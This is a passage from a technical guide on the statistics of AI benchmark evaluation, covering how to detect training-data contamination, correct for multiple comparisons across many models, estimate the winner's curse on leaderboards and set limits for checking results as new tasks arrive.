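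Fresh tasks that closely resemble older ones hide contamination rather than create a false sign of it. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find precedents for eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Six resembled questions on Mathematics Stack Exchange, one was on Quora, and one was on a tutoring site. If a model would solve 80% of such problems unaided but remembers all eight, its score on the contest rises by 5.3 points, which would offset about half of a 10-point fall from the previous year. The real effect was probably smaller, because most of the eight were easy.

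An incorrect cutoff usually has the same effect. If the model's training data extends past the stated date, some tasks it has seen end up in the fresh set, and if the data stops earlier, some unseen tasks end up in the old set. Both errors make the two sets more alike and shrink the fall. Even a correct date is not a sharp boundary, because a problem published a month before the cutoff has had little time to spread across the web. In ProofBench, the six problems of the 2024 US team selection test count as fresh for o3 but old for DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose stated cutoff is one month later.

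Finally, later tasks may require knowledge that the model doesn't have. Forecasting questions are an extreme case. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability of events from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, after the outcomes were known. In the main set of 208 questions, 11 models had cutoffs late enough that their training data could have included some of the outcomes. All 11 were more accurate on those questions than on the later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. By the two-sample formula, six of the 11 differences exceed 1.96 standard errors. The smallest of the 11, for GPT-5.4 Mini, is based on 27 old questions and has a margin of error of about ±20 points.

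The models may have remembered the outcomes of the earlier events. They also knew more about the months leading up to those events, so the later questions would have been harder for them even if no outcome had leaked. Douven shifted every cutoff by a month in each direction, and the average difference stayed at about 17 points. This check guards against small errors in the cutoff dates, but it can't separate remembered outcomes from useful background knowledge.

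### Comparing the fall with that of people or clean models

An evaluator can estimate the change in difficulty from the scores of people or models that have not seen the old tasks. For contests, each year's human contestants are the obvious choice. Balunovic and colleagues plotted each model's AIME 2024 score against its AIME 2025 score and drew a line connecting the scores that corresponded to the same human percentile in both years. If the top tenth of contestants solved, say, 12 problems in one year and 10 in the next, an uncontaminated model that solved 10 in the second year should have solved about 12 in the first.

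Many models were above this line, often by 10 to 20 points, which means they did better on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 results. QwQ-Preview-32B was about 40 points above it. The gaps between 2024 and 2025 were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data. The team concludes that most leading models had been trained on AIME 2024 problems.

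Contestants number in the thousands, so their average adds little random error, and most of the uncertainty comes from the models' scores. If each score has a margin of ±11.6 points, as in the earlier example based on LeetCode, the difference between two scores has a margin of about ±16 points. An excess of 10 points for one model could therefore easily be due to chance, 20 points probably isn't, and 40 points is far outside the margin. Adjusting for human scores may narrow these margins a little by removing differences in difficulty that affect people and models alike.

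The large number of models above the human line is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems, because they all attempted the same 60 problems. If AIME 2024 happened to contain more problems that suit AI models, such as algebra solvable by routine calculation, every model would rise above the line. Human scores can't correct for that. The HMMT result is evidence against a general change in how models compare with people, but not against a peculiarity of AIME 2024. The case for contamination is strongest for QwQ-Preview-32B, because its excess is much larger than that of other models on the same problems.

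Other AI models are closer to the suspect in what they find difficult. If $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the suspect model's scores on the old and fresh tasks, and $\hat q_1$ and $\hat q_2$ are those of a model known to be clean, the evaluator estimates

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)-(\hat q_1-\hat q_2)$$

Comparing the two models' score changes cancels any change in difficulty that affects both equally, but it adds the random error in two more scores. Suppose both models would score 80% on both sets, but memorised answers raise the suspect's score on the old tasks to 90%. If the two models' results on each task were unrelated, the clean model would add a variance of 0.16 per task in each set, and the evaluator would need 448 tasks in each set instead of the 197 needed to test the suspect alone. In practice, the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. If they agree as often as Wang's rule implies,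 about 260 tasks in each set are enough. Extra attempts at each task also help more than they do when testing the suspect alone, because much of the remaining error is variation between attempts.

A suitable clean model is hard to find because a model with a cutoff before all the old tasks is usually older and weaker. Douven's study included five small models that run on an ordinary computer, four of which had cutoffs too early for any of the outcomes to have leaked. Douven scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The averaged forecasts of ten larger commercial models scored 0.254 on the full set and 0.312 on 94 questions that were new to every model. The averaged forecasts of the small models scored 0.345 and 0.340. The small models' score was therefore 36% higher than the commercial models'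 on the full set, but only 9% higher on the new questions.

This doesn't rule out harder questions as the cause, because the small models are a poor gauge of difficulty. Answering 50% every time requires no knowledge and gives a Brier score of 0.25. The small models did worse than that, so they could hardly have done much worse on harder questions. A useful comparison model has to solve enough of the tasks, and fail enough of them, for its score to change with difficulty.

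### Questions with and without a fall, from the same papers

How the questions are written can also determine whether a fall appears. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) started from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers published from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that take more than five steps to solve and have one definite answer. Another model removed trivial and duplicate questions. People checked the remaining 1,690 and rejected 47, which left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers.

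Eight models answered the questions, two from each of four developers, and each developer's two models had different cutoffs. If the models had memorised the papers, they should have done worse on questions from after their cutoffs. On average they did 2.19 points better. In physics, all eight scored higher on the later questions, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics, six scored higher and two lower.

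Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78 points for the average rise (p = 0.010), treating the eight models' results in two subjects as 16 independent observations. But within each subject the models answered the same questions, so a few easy physics papers in the later months could have raised all eight scores at once. With the physics questions split evenly at the cutoff, the difference between one model's scores on the two halves has a standard error of about 3 points. If the eight models' scores moved together perfectly, the interval for the overall average would run from about −2 to +7 points, so the data are better evidence against a large fall than for a real rise.

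The team then made different questions from the same material by removing five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract and asking three of the models to fill in the blanks. This time scores were lower after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama-4-Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On abstracts from RealMath, an earlier set of questions based on research papers, three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

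Zhang and colleagues report no intervals for these falls. Their own test had 2,000 blanks from 400 papers. If half came from before the cutoff, a fall has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, and more if blanks in the same abstract tend to be easy or hard together. The falls in this test could therefore easily be due to chance. The RealMath falls are larger and appear in all three models, although these models, too, all answered the same questions.

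More direct evidence comes from OLMo 2, an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. The team took 40 papers known to be in that data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question about each. They then estimated how much each of 10,000 training documents influenced the model's answers. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper had the most influence in 31 of 40 cases and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it came first in only 7 cases and was in the top three in 10. The model's answers to the generated questions therefore depended little on the source papers, even though it had been trained on them.

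Models can have the source of a question in their training data and still do no better on it than on later questions, which weakens any conclusion from the absence of a fall in scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that the absence of a fall does not rule out contamination. The result may still reassure someone who wants to know whether a score is inflated, since training on the papers apparently didn't help, but it is almost no evidence about whether the material was in the training data.

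Dekoninck and colleagues also cite the absence of a fall in accuracy as evidence that MathArena's monthly sets have not leaked, and their questions also come from research papers. At 60% accuracy, a comparison of two editions of 50 questions each can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more. Even a much larger comparison might show no fall for questions of this kind. To support a claim that an old test is clean, researchers need an equivalence test, which takes about 1,100 tasks in each set for a margin of 5 points at 80% accuracy.

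A positive result also needs more caution. Contamination did not raise the later scores in *Test of Time*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones, which would make the questions easier. If the mix of questions can change enough to raise scores by two points, it can also change enough to lower them, so a fall of two or three points on some other test is weak evidence of contamination even when it is statistically significant.

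Their experiment with LiveCodeBench is more favourable to the before-and-after test. They had o4-mini rewrite 400 of its programming problems, changing the story, names and test values but keeping the solution method. For example, a problem about finding two numbers with a given sum became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both done worse on the original problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but this drop was no longer clear on the rewritten problems.

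The team presents this as a sign of how fragile the test is, but the fall's disappearance after rewriting fits better with models having remembered the original wording of the old problems. If the later problems had been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewriting, because the solutions were the same. The evidence covers only two models, and the team shows the results as monthly curves without testing whether the change could be due to chance.

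### Rewording the old tasks

An evaluator can also compare a model's score on the old tasks with its score on reworded versions of them, which requires no fresh tasks. Each task then has a counterpart of similar difficulty, so the comparison is paired. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev developed this idea into a statistical test, ConStat, in 2024. It tests for performance that doesn't carry over to the new version, and uses other models' results to correct for differences in difficulty between the versions.

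*MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) applied the approach to 121 olympiad problems that ask for an object with certain properties, such as a matrix. GPT-4o reworded the problems, and 12 models attempted both versions. Most scored about the same on both, but OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points lower on the reworded ones, with a margin of ±3.6. That drop would be significant if o1-mini had been the only model tested, but it is not significant after correcting for testing 12 models.

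Pairing made it possible to measure such a small gap. The model solved about 27% of the problems, so one attempt at each problem in two unrelated sets of 121 would have given a margin of error of about ±11 points. But a narrow interval doesn't show what caused the gap. An AI model that rewrites a problem may leave out a condition, add a confusing detail or clarify an obscure sentence. If the new version is harder, a model that has never seen the original will also do worse on it.

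The opposite error is just as likely, because memory can survive rewording. A model that has learned the trick behind a problem, or recognises it despite new names, will solve both versions. Balunovic and colleagues make this objection to altered problems in general and prefer new problems, which need new ideas. A rewording test is therefore best at detecting memory of the exact text.

Zhang's team combined both methods on Wikipedia questions and got mixed results. The team wrote multiple-choice questions about dated events, then had o4-mini reword them without changing the answers. With rewording, the fall in score after the model's cutoff shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.7 to 0.6 for GPT-3.5-turbo, while GPT-4 went from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 2.8. Most of GPT-4o-mini's fall may have remained because the model had memorized the events themselves, which the reworded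 questions still asked about.

Rewording both the old and the fresh tasks separates some of these explanations. If rewording makes tasks harder, scores should fall on both sets, but if the model remembers the original text, rewording should lower only the score on the old set. The evaluator subtracts the drop on the fresh set from the drop on the old set, as with a clean comparison model. By the same calculation, detecting a 10-point effect with one attempt per version takes about 260 tasks in each set. Repeated attempts reduce that number because each task serves as its own control. This design still misses contamination when what the model remembers also helps it solve the reworded tasks.

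### Looking for traces of the tasks themselves

Some methods look for signs that a model was trained on particular text, and do not use its score. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 checks gave the correct answer.

One part of the study gave each method only about 2,000 documents, about the size of a standard test set. LLM Dataset Inference compares how well a model predicts the suspect text with how well it predicts similar text known to be unseen. It was right in 28 of 32 checks when both texts came from the same source. When they differed in content or style, it could mistake the difference for a sign of training. Unequal difficulty causes the same problem in the before-and-after test. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another AI model to write the comparison text. It was right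 in only 12 of 32 checks because 2,000 documents were too few to train that model. CoDeC checks whether an example from the same dataset makes the model less confident in its predictions. It was right in 16 of 32 checks, but only because it flagged every set, including the half that the models had not seen.

All three methods need the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which many developers of closed models don't provide. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) works without them on software bug-fixing tests, where the tasks come from public code projects. It gives the model the beginnings of distinctive lines from a project and counts how often the model completes them exactly. If the model does so more often than chance would explain, the method classifies the project as part of the training data. It then checks whether the fix that a task asks for was already in the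 project's code at the model's cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean tasks.

With this information, an evaluator can compare scores on seen and unseen tasks within one old test. Wu and colleagues did so for the ten best entries on each of two bug-fixing tests, SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. On tasks of medium difficulty, most solve rates fell by more than a fifth, for example from 50% to below 40%, once the team removed the tasks it judged contaminated. Looking only at medium tasks removes some of the differences in difficulty, but it leaves few tasks to compare. Only 42 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in this group, even before any removals.

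The relative drop shrank from 40% for entries from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are better at solving problems they have not seen. The same pattern would appear if newer models had memorised as many fixes as older ones, because a model that can already solve most of the tasks gains little from having seen the answers.

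## Comparing many models at once

An evaluator who tests 20 models on the same tasks can compare 190 pairs. If all 20 are equally good and each pair gets an ordinary test at the 5% level, chance alone produces nine or ten "significant" differences on average. The probability of at least one is about 92%. To limit that risk to 5%, the evaluator must require stronger evidence for each pair, which takes more tasks.

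The 92% figure applies when the scores are equally noisy and normally distributed. The chance would be almost 100% if the 190 tests were independent, but they aren't, because one model's lucky score affects all 19 of its comparisons.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which leaves 0.00026 for each of the 190 pairs. A single sign test can reach significance when one model solves 6 problems that the other misses and the reverse never happens. With 190 comparisons, the model must solve 13 such problems, which is a lead of 43 points on a 30-problem contest. At 80% accuracy, the number of tasks needed to detect a 10-point lead rises from 126 to 323.

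| What the evaluator compares | Tests | Limit for each p-value | Smallest clean sweep that passes | Tasks to detect a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 0.05 | 6-0 | 126 |
| One model with 5 rivals | 5 | 0.01 | 8-0 | 187 |
| One model with 19 rivals | 19 | 0.0026 | 10-0 | 237 |
| All pairs among 20 models | 190 | 0.00026 | 13-0 | 323 |
| All pairs among 51 models | 1,275 | 0.00004 | 16-0 | 393 |

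The number of tasks grows slowly compared with the number of tests. Most of the extra cost comes from the first few dozen comparisons.

### Two error rates

*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) defines the family-wise error rate as the probability of any false rejection, which here means declaring at least one difference that does not exist. If an evaluator keeps this rate at 5%, there is a 95% chance that none of the declared differences are false. The false discovery rate is a more lenient criterion, defined as the expected share of declared differences that are false. An evaluator who keeps it at 5% and declares 60 differences should expect about three to be false.

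Whether to control the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate depends on how the results will be used. A developer who announces that a new model beats three named rivals will probably see each claim quoted separately, so even one false claim does damage, and the family-wise rate is the right one to control. A team that scans 57 school subjects for those where a new version got worse will recheck the suspicious ones anyway, so it can tolerate a few false alarms. Controlling the false discovery rate lets that team find more of the real declines.

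A developer who names a model before the test and claims only that it beats all 19 of its rivals does not need to correct for multiple comparisons. If the claim is false, at least one rival is as good or better, and an ordinary test against that rival at the 5% level already limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. Power is lower, though, because all 19 tests have to succeed. A claim that the model beats at least one of the 19 does need a correction, because it is far easier to reach by luck.

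### Three corrections on five p-values

Suppose a new model solves 26 of 30 tasks, rivals A to D each solve 17, and rival E solves 22. The exact sign test gives a different p-value for each rival. The p-values differ even among A to D, which have the same score, because the number of tasks solved by either the rival or the new model, but not both, is different for each.

| Rival | Split | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
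|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9-0 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 10-1 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 11-2 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| D | 13-4 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 8-4 | 0.39 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the new model significantly beats A, B, C and D. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the five comparisons, so each p-value has to be at most 0.01, and only the win over A remains significant. Each comparison between equally good models then has at most a 1% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most 5%, however the comparisons are correlated.

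Holm's procedure, from 1979, sorts the p-values and tests the smallest at 0.05/5, the next at 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A and B pass, but C fails, so D and E can't be declared different either. Even with these relaxed limits, the chance of any false rejection is at most 5%. Suppose three of the five rivals are really as good as the new model. Just before the first false rejection, none of those three has been rejected, so at least three hypotheses remain and the limit is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of three true null hypotheses gives a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm's procedure always finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni with the same guarantee, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values.

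The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995) controls the false discovery rate. Its limits rise in equal steps, from 0.01 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that is within its own limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant, even those that exceed their own limits. Here the largest such p-value is the one for model C, so the evaluator concludes that the new model beats A, B and C. The original guarantee is for independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of positive correlation. Comparisons of every model with every other do not quite meet either condition, because a lucky score for model B shrinks A's lead over B while widening B's lead over C.

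*evalci*, the comparison software mentioned earlier, offers both the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. Its reanalysis of a published ranking applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of nine models, using their scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065. These values are identical because the software multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons remaining, then raises any result smaller than the previous one to match it.

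By the two-sample formula, the three gaps have uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03, so they would have passed without the Holm correction. The software treated the scores as if they came from separate samples because the models' answers to individual questions were not public. If Wang's rule holds for these models, comparing them question by question would remove about half the variance, and all three gaps would pass even after the correction. According to the reanalysis, three is an upper bound.

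The other five gaps all have a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 0.0001. The software estimates p-values by random shuffling, and 0.0001 is about the smallest it can report from 10,000 shuffles. If an evaluator compared 190 pairs with only 1,000 shuffles each, every corrected p-value would be at least 0.19, so no gap could be statistically significant, however large.

### Using the correlation between models

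Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, in which false positives never coincide. When 20 models attempt the same tasks, false positives often do coincide, and a permutation method can account for this. If all the models are equally good, it makes no difference which model got which result on a given task. The evaluator therefore shuffles the 20 results within each task, which preserves the task's difficulty, then calculates the gap between every pair of models in standard errors and records the largest. After 10,000 rounds, the evaluator uses the value that the largest gap exceeded in only 5% of rounds as the threshold for every pair.

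For 20 equally noisy and equally correlated models, the limit is about 3.54 standard errors, compared with 3.65 for Bonferroni. This reduces the number of tasks needed by only about 5%. The reduction is larger if several models are near-copies of each other, because their comparisons with other models tend to give the same result. It can also be larger on small test sets. Two models that disagree on fewer than 13 tasks can't reach significance at the 0.00026 level, so they can't produce a false positive, but Bonferroni still counts that pair among the 190 comparisons.

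If some models are much worse than others, shuffling mixes their failures into the strong models' results, and the limit may be wrong for the comparisons that matter most. Arawjo also considers familiar corrections such as Bonferroni too strict for models tested on the same tasks. The *evalstats* software instead widens the intervals for all pairwise differences just enough that they hold simultaneously, then puts models with no clear difference between them in the same band.

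### Which model is best

Readers of a ranking often care only whether the top model is really the best. Multiple comparisons with the best, a method statisticians developed in the 1980s, gives a set of models, any of which may be the best. A model stays in the set unless another model beats it by more than a limit, which the evaluator chooses so that the truly best model stays in with 95% probability. For 20 equally noisy models, the limit is about 2.63 standard errors. This is lower than the limit for comparing all 190 pairs, because only the 19 comparisons involving the best model can exclude it.

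On 30 tasks at 80% accuracy, 2.63 standard errors is 19 points, so any model that solved up to five fewer tasks than the leader could still be the best. With 300 tasks, the limit falls to 6 points.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) applied the method to data modelled on a large public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the reported winner was the best model on the full population of prompts 0–58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models and included the true best at least 95% of the time. The same instability appeared in a simulation of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

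The figure of 0–58% is less alarming than it sounds. If ten models are within half a point of each other, the reported winner will usually not be the best, but picking it loses at most half a point. The size of the set is more useful, since it shows how many models a buyer could choose among on price or speed. The researchers built their sets with a paired bootstrap, which resamples prompts and keeps every model's result on each one. This may be fine for large benchmarks, but the bootstrap is unreliable with only a few dozen tasks, so sign tests with a Holm correction are safer there.

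An evaluator who only wants to confirm that the top scorer is best, and will otherwise make no claim, can use a less strict test. If the models' scores are about equally noisy, the leader only has to beat every rival in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, even though the evaluator picked the leader after seeing the scores. When two models are equally good, one of them passes this test by luck 5% of the time. With more than two equally good models, a false winner is less likely because the gap between first and second place tends to shrink. Most leaders of real rankings fail this test because the runner-up is too close.

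### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the range of positions a model could occupy. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to build one from pairwise tests. The evaluator tests the model against each of the others in both directions and applies Holm's procedure to each direction separately, at 2.5%. If three of 20 models are significantly better than the model and eight are significantly worse, its rank interval is 4th to 12th.

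A 95% confidence level can apply to each model's interval separately or to all the intervals together. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes this distinction. With 20 models, an interval for one model named in advance needs only that model's 19 comparisons, while intervals meant to be all correct together need every pair. If the 20 intervals are separate, one will be wrong on average. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that separate intervals do not support choosing a model after looking at the ranking, which is what most readers do.

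They also compared their method with bootstrap rank intervals in simulations with 10 and 30 models. Without ties, both methods contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time. When some models were exactly equal, that rate fell to 66% for the bootstrap but stayed at 98% for their method. If five models are tied for first, each could rank anywhere from first to fifth. But the bootstrap resamples the observed tasks, so the model that happened to do best on those tasks keeps coming out ahead.

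*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much rankings depend on what counts as one observation. It uses 15 models' answers to 100 questions in each of 57 MMLU subjects, with each question asked using 100 prompt wordings. Treating all 570,000 answers per model as independent, which compares the models on these exact questions, gave each model a single rank with no uncertainty. Treating the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, which compares the models on knowledge in general, made the intervals overlap, and three models could have been in fourth place. The paper also suggests ignoring differences below a margin chosen in advance, such as two points, because a very large test can detect differences too small to matter.

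MathArena's ranges of ranks are intervals of this kind. Balunovic and colleagues compute them from paired permutation tests and present them as 95% intervals, but describe no correction for the number of models. Their AIME 2025 table has 51 models, so each interval is based on 50 tests.

GPT-5's range of first to ninth shows the effect. The range ends at ninth because 42 models tested as significantly worse. Three of them scored 89.2%, against GPT-5's 95.0%, a gap of seven answers out of 120. The test treats each of the four attempts at a problem as a separate pair, so the seven answers could come from as few as two problems. At the other extreme, GPT-5 might have done better by one answer on each of seven problems and worse on none. A sign test on problems would then give p = 0.016, which is below 0.05 but far above the Bonferroni limit of 0.001 for 50 comparisons.

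Nine models have intervals that include first place on that contest. An analysis by problem that corrected for multiple comparisons would include more. The lack of correction matters less than 50 tests would suggest, because a false positive is likely only between models of about equal strength, and dozens of the 51 are clearly weaker than GPT-5. The intervals are best read as rough groupings of models on that contest's particular problems.

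### Why the top score is too high

Chance is equally likely to raise or lower any one model's score, but the model at the top of a ranking is more often one whose score was raised. Its score therefore overstates its ability on average, even if every test was fair. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value.

If 20 models are equally good, each with 80% accuracy on 30 tasks, Wang's rule implies that about half the variance in a score comes from the tasks and affects every model alike. The other half is specific to each model and corresponds to a standard error of 5.2 points. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the top score overstates the model's accuracy by about 9.7 points on average.

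| Equally good models | Average excess of the top score, 30 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 6.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 7.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 9.6 points | 4.8 points |

If 20 models would each solve 80% of such tasks, the best score among them on a 30-problem contest is expected to be about 90%. Keeping the expected best score within one percentage point of 80% would take about 2,800 tasks.

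Real models differ in ability, which makes the excess smaller. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the excess for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly ranked the models on a random sample of the tasks and measured how much higher the top model scored on that sample than on the full set. Each sample was smaller than the full set, for example 268 of 500 tasks, so that chance could reorder closely matched models as often as it should. They then scaled the average excess down to match the size of the full set.

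On the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, with an estimated excess of 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The excess was larger on the two smallest sets, which have 50 tasks each. The leader's score fell from 69.0% to 65.9% on a test of airline customer service and from 86.8% to 82.9% on a test of following instructions.

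To check the method, Xu's team split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score dropped by an average of 2.4 points. After the correction, the average error was 0.7 points. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction removed most of the average bias but reduced the typical error of the winner's score only from 2.0 to 1.6 points, because it compensates for the average luck and can't determine how lucky a particular winner was. Xu and colleagues note that it can also overcorrect when real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

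They also group models whose 80% rank intervals share a position, which puts 13 entries in the top group on SWE-bench Verified. With 95% intervals, the group grows to 24. The number of "tied" leaders should therefore be reported with the confidence level.

### Unreported variants

The calculations above require knowing how many models were tested. If a developer privately tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score, the other nine add to the winner's curse, but readers can't count them.

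Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and a statistical model turns their votes into scores. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were on the Arena between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the ranking.

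They tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated a developer who picks the best of many variants, but reported inconsistent gains of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another.

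LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depend on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers chose this difference arbitrarily. It put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said the effect fades as new users vote. It added that the two copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, that the policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could use it.

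Both sides are partly right. The copies' margins were about ±20 points, a standard error of about 10, so a gap of 17 between them is ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by picking the highest score. With a standard error of 10, the best of 20 identical copies would score about 19 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible after more votes. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real. Choosing the better version then improves the product, as LMArena argues, though that version's score is still likely to be somewhat inflated.

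Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and to limit variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena (2025) published a weaker policy in May of that year. If a developer tests more than ten models in parallel before release, it marks the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

New votes are a good remedy, but a fixed test set doesn't have them. A developer who tries ten equally good versions on the 30 problems of a contest and publishes the best result gains about 8 points. Rerunning the winner on the same problems removes the luck in its attempts, but not any advantage it has from happening to suit those problems. The developer can avoid the bias by using older tasks to choose a version and testing only that version on the fresh ones. Otherwise, readers need to know at least how many versions the developer tried.

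### The case against correcting

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. On 30 tasks at 80% accuracy, the smallest lead that a single comparison can detect with 80% power is about 20 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs, it rises to 33 points. An evaluator who corrects for every comparison will therefore miss nearly all the real differences between good models. For some decisions, missing a real improvement is as harmful as accepting a false one.

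A second objection is that nobody can say which comparisons belong in the same family. A developer who compares a new model with one rival and finds a 6-0 split can report a significant lead, but an independent evaluator who finds the same split while testing 20 models cannot. The evidence about the two models is the same, yet the evaluator has to draw a weaker conclusion because they tested more models. If the family should include every comparison anyone makes on a benchmark, the significance threshold becomes impossibly strict.

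The objection is right about the strength of the evidence for a single pair. But the correction limits how often a search through many pairs will report a false result, so it matters whether the evaluator was searching. An evaluator who names the main comparison before the test, such as the new model against its predecessor, can test it at the full 5% level and treat all other pairs as exploratory, however many there are.

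An evaluator can also test each claim at the full 5% level by fixing the order of the claims in advance and stopping at the first failure. The chance of reporting any false claim is still at most 5%, because the evaluator would first have to get a false positive on the earliest comparison in the order that has no real difference. With the five p-values above, the order D, C, B, A, E yields four significant wins, more than any of the three corrections. But an evaluator who starts with E fails on the first test and has no significant wins to report.

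The Fallback procedure, which Hartog and Lei describe as part of a larger family of such methods, reduces that risk. Each comparison gets its own share of the 5%, and a comparison that succeeds adds its whole limit to the next one's share. Suppose the order is E, A, B, C, D, with 1% each. E fails and its share is lost. A succeeds at 1%, B at 2% and C at 3%, but D just fails at 4%. The evaluator can report three wins, one more than with Holm, with the same 5% limit on any false claim. This works only if the evaluator fixes the order before seeing results, ideally in a dated public document. Checking one comparison repeatedly as tasks arrive needs a separate correction.

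Hierarchical models pull noisy estimates towards the average and don't use p-value thresholds. Suppose AI models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 80%, and the chance error specific to each model has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. An AI model that scores 92% then gets an estimate of about 86%. This adjustment shrinks false gaps between models and reduces the winner's curse. Adding more models makes the estimated spread more precise, whereas correcting p-values for more comparisons makes the threshold stricter.

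This correction also reduces the lead of a new model that really is far ahead of the field, which is a serious drawback when testing a claim that a new model is a leap forward. It doesn't account for unreported variants either, because it uses only the scores that the developer publishes.

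## Checking results at planned points as tasks arrive

Fresh tasks often arrive in batches, such as one contest a month, and evaluators tend to check the results after each batch. If an evaluator compares two equally good models after each of five equal batches and announces a winner as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, the false positive rate is about 14%. Clinical researchers avoid this by setting a stricter p-value threshold for each check in advance, and AI evaluators can use the same thresholds.

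Each additional look raises the probability that chance alone will produce a significant gap. With five unrelated sets of tasks, the false positive rate would be $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. The rate is lower here because each look includes all the earlier tasks, so the results are correlated. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports rates of 14.2% for five looks, 37.4% for 100 and 53.0% for 1,000, which Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969.

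Testing even twice can raise the false positive rate. An evaluator who gets a p-value of 8% on one contest may decide to add the next contest and test again. If the evaluator would do this after any non-significant result, the false positive rate for two contests of equal size is 8.3%.

One remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an early calculation showing that ten looks raise the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look brings the rate back to 5%. McPherson also urged researchers to specify the number and timing of looks in the trial's protocol.

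### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming limits

In a group sequential design, the evaluator fixes the maximum number of tasks $N$ and the points at which to look. The information fraction at look $k$ is the share of tasks completed by then, $t_k = n_k/N$. The evaluator divides the lead by its standard error to get $Z_k$, and stops if $Z_k$ is at least $u_k$ in either direction. For a 5% false positive rate, the limits must satisfy

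$$\Pr(|Z_k| \ge u_k \text{ for at least one } k) = 0.05$$

when the models are equally good.

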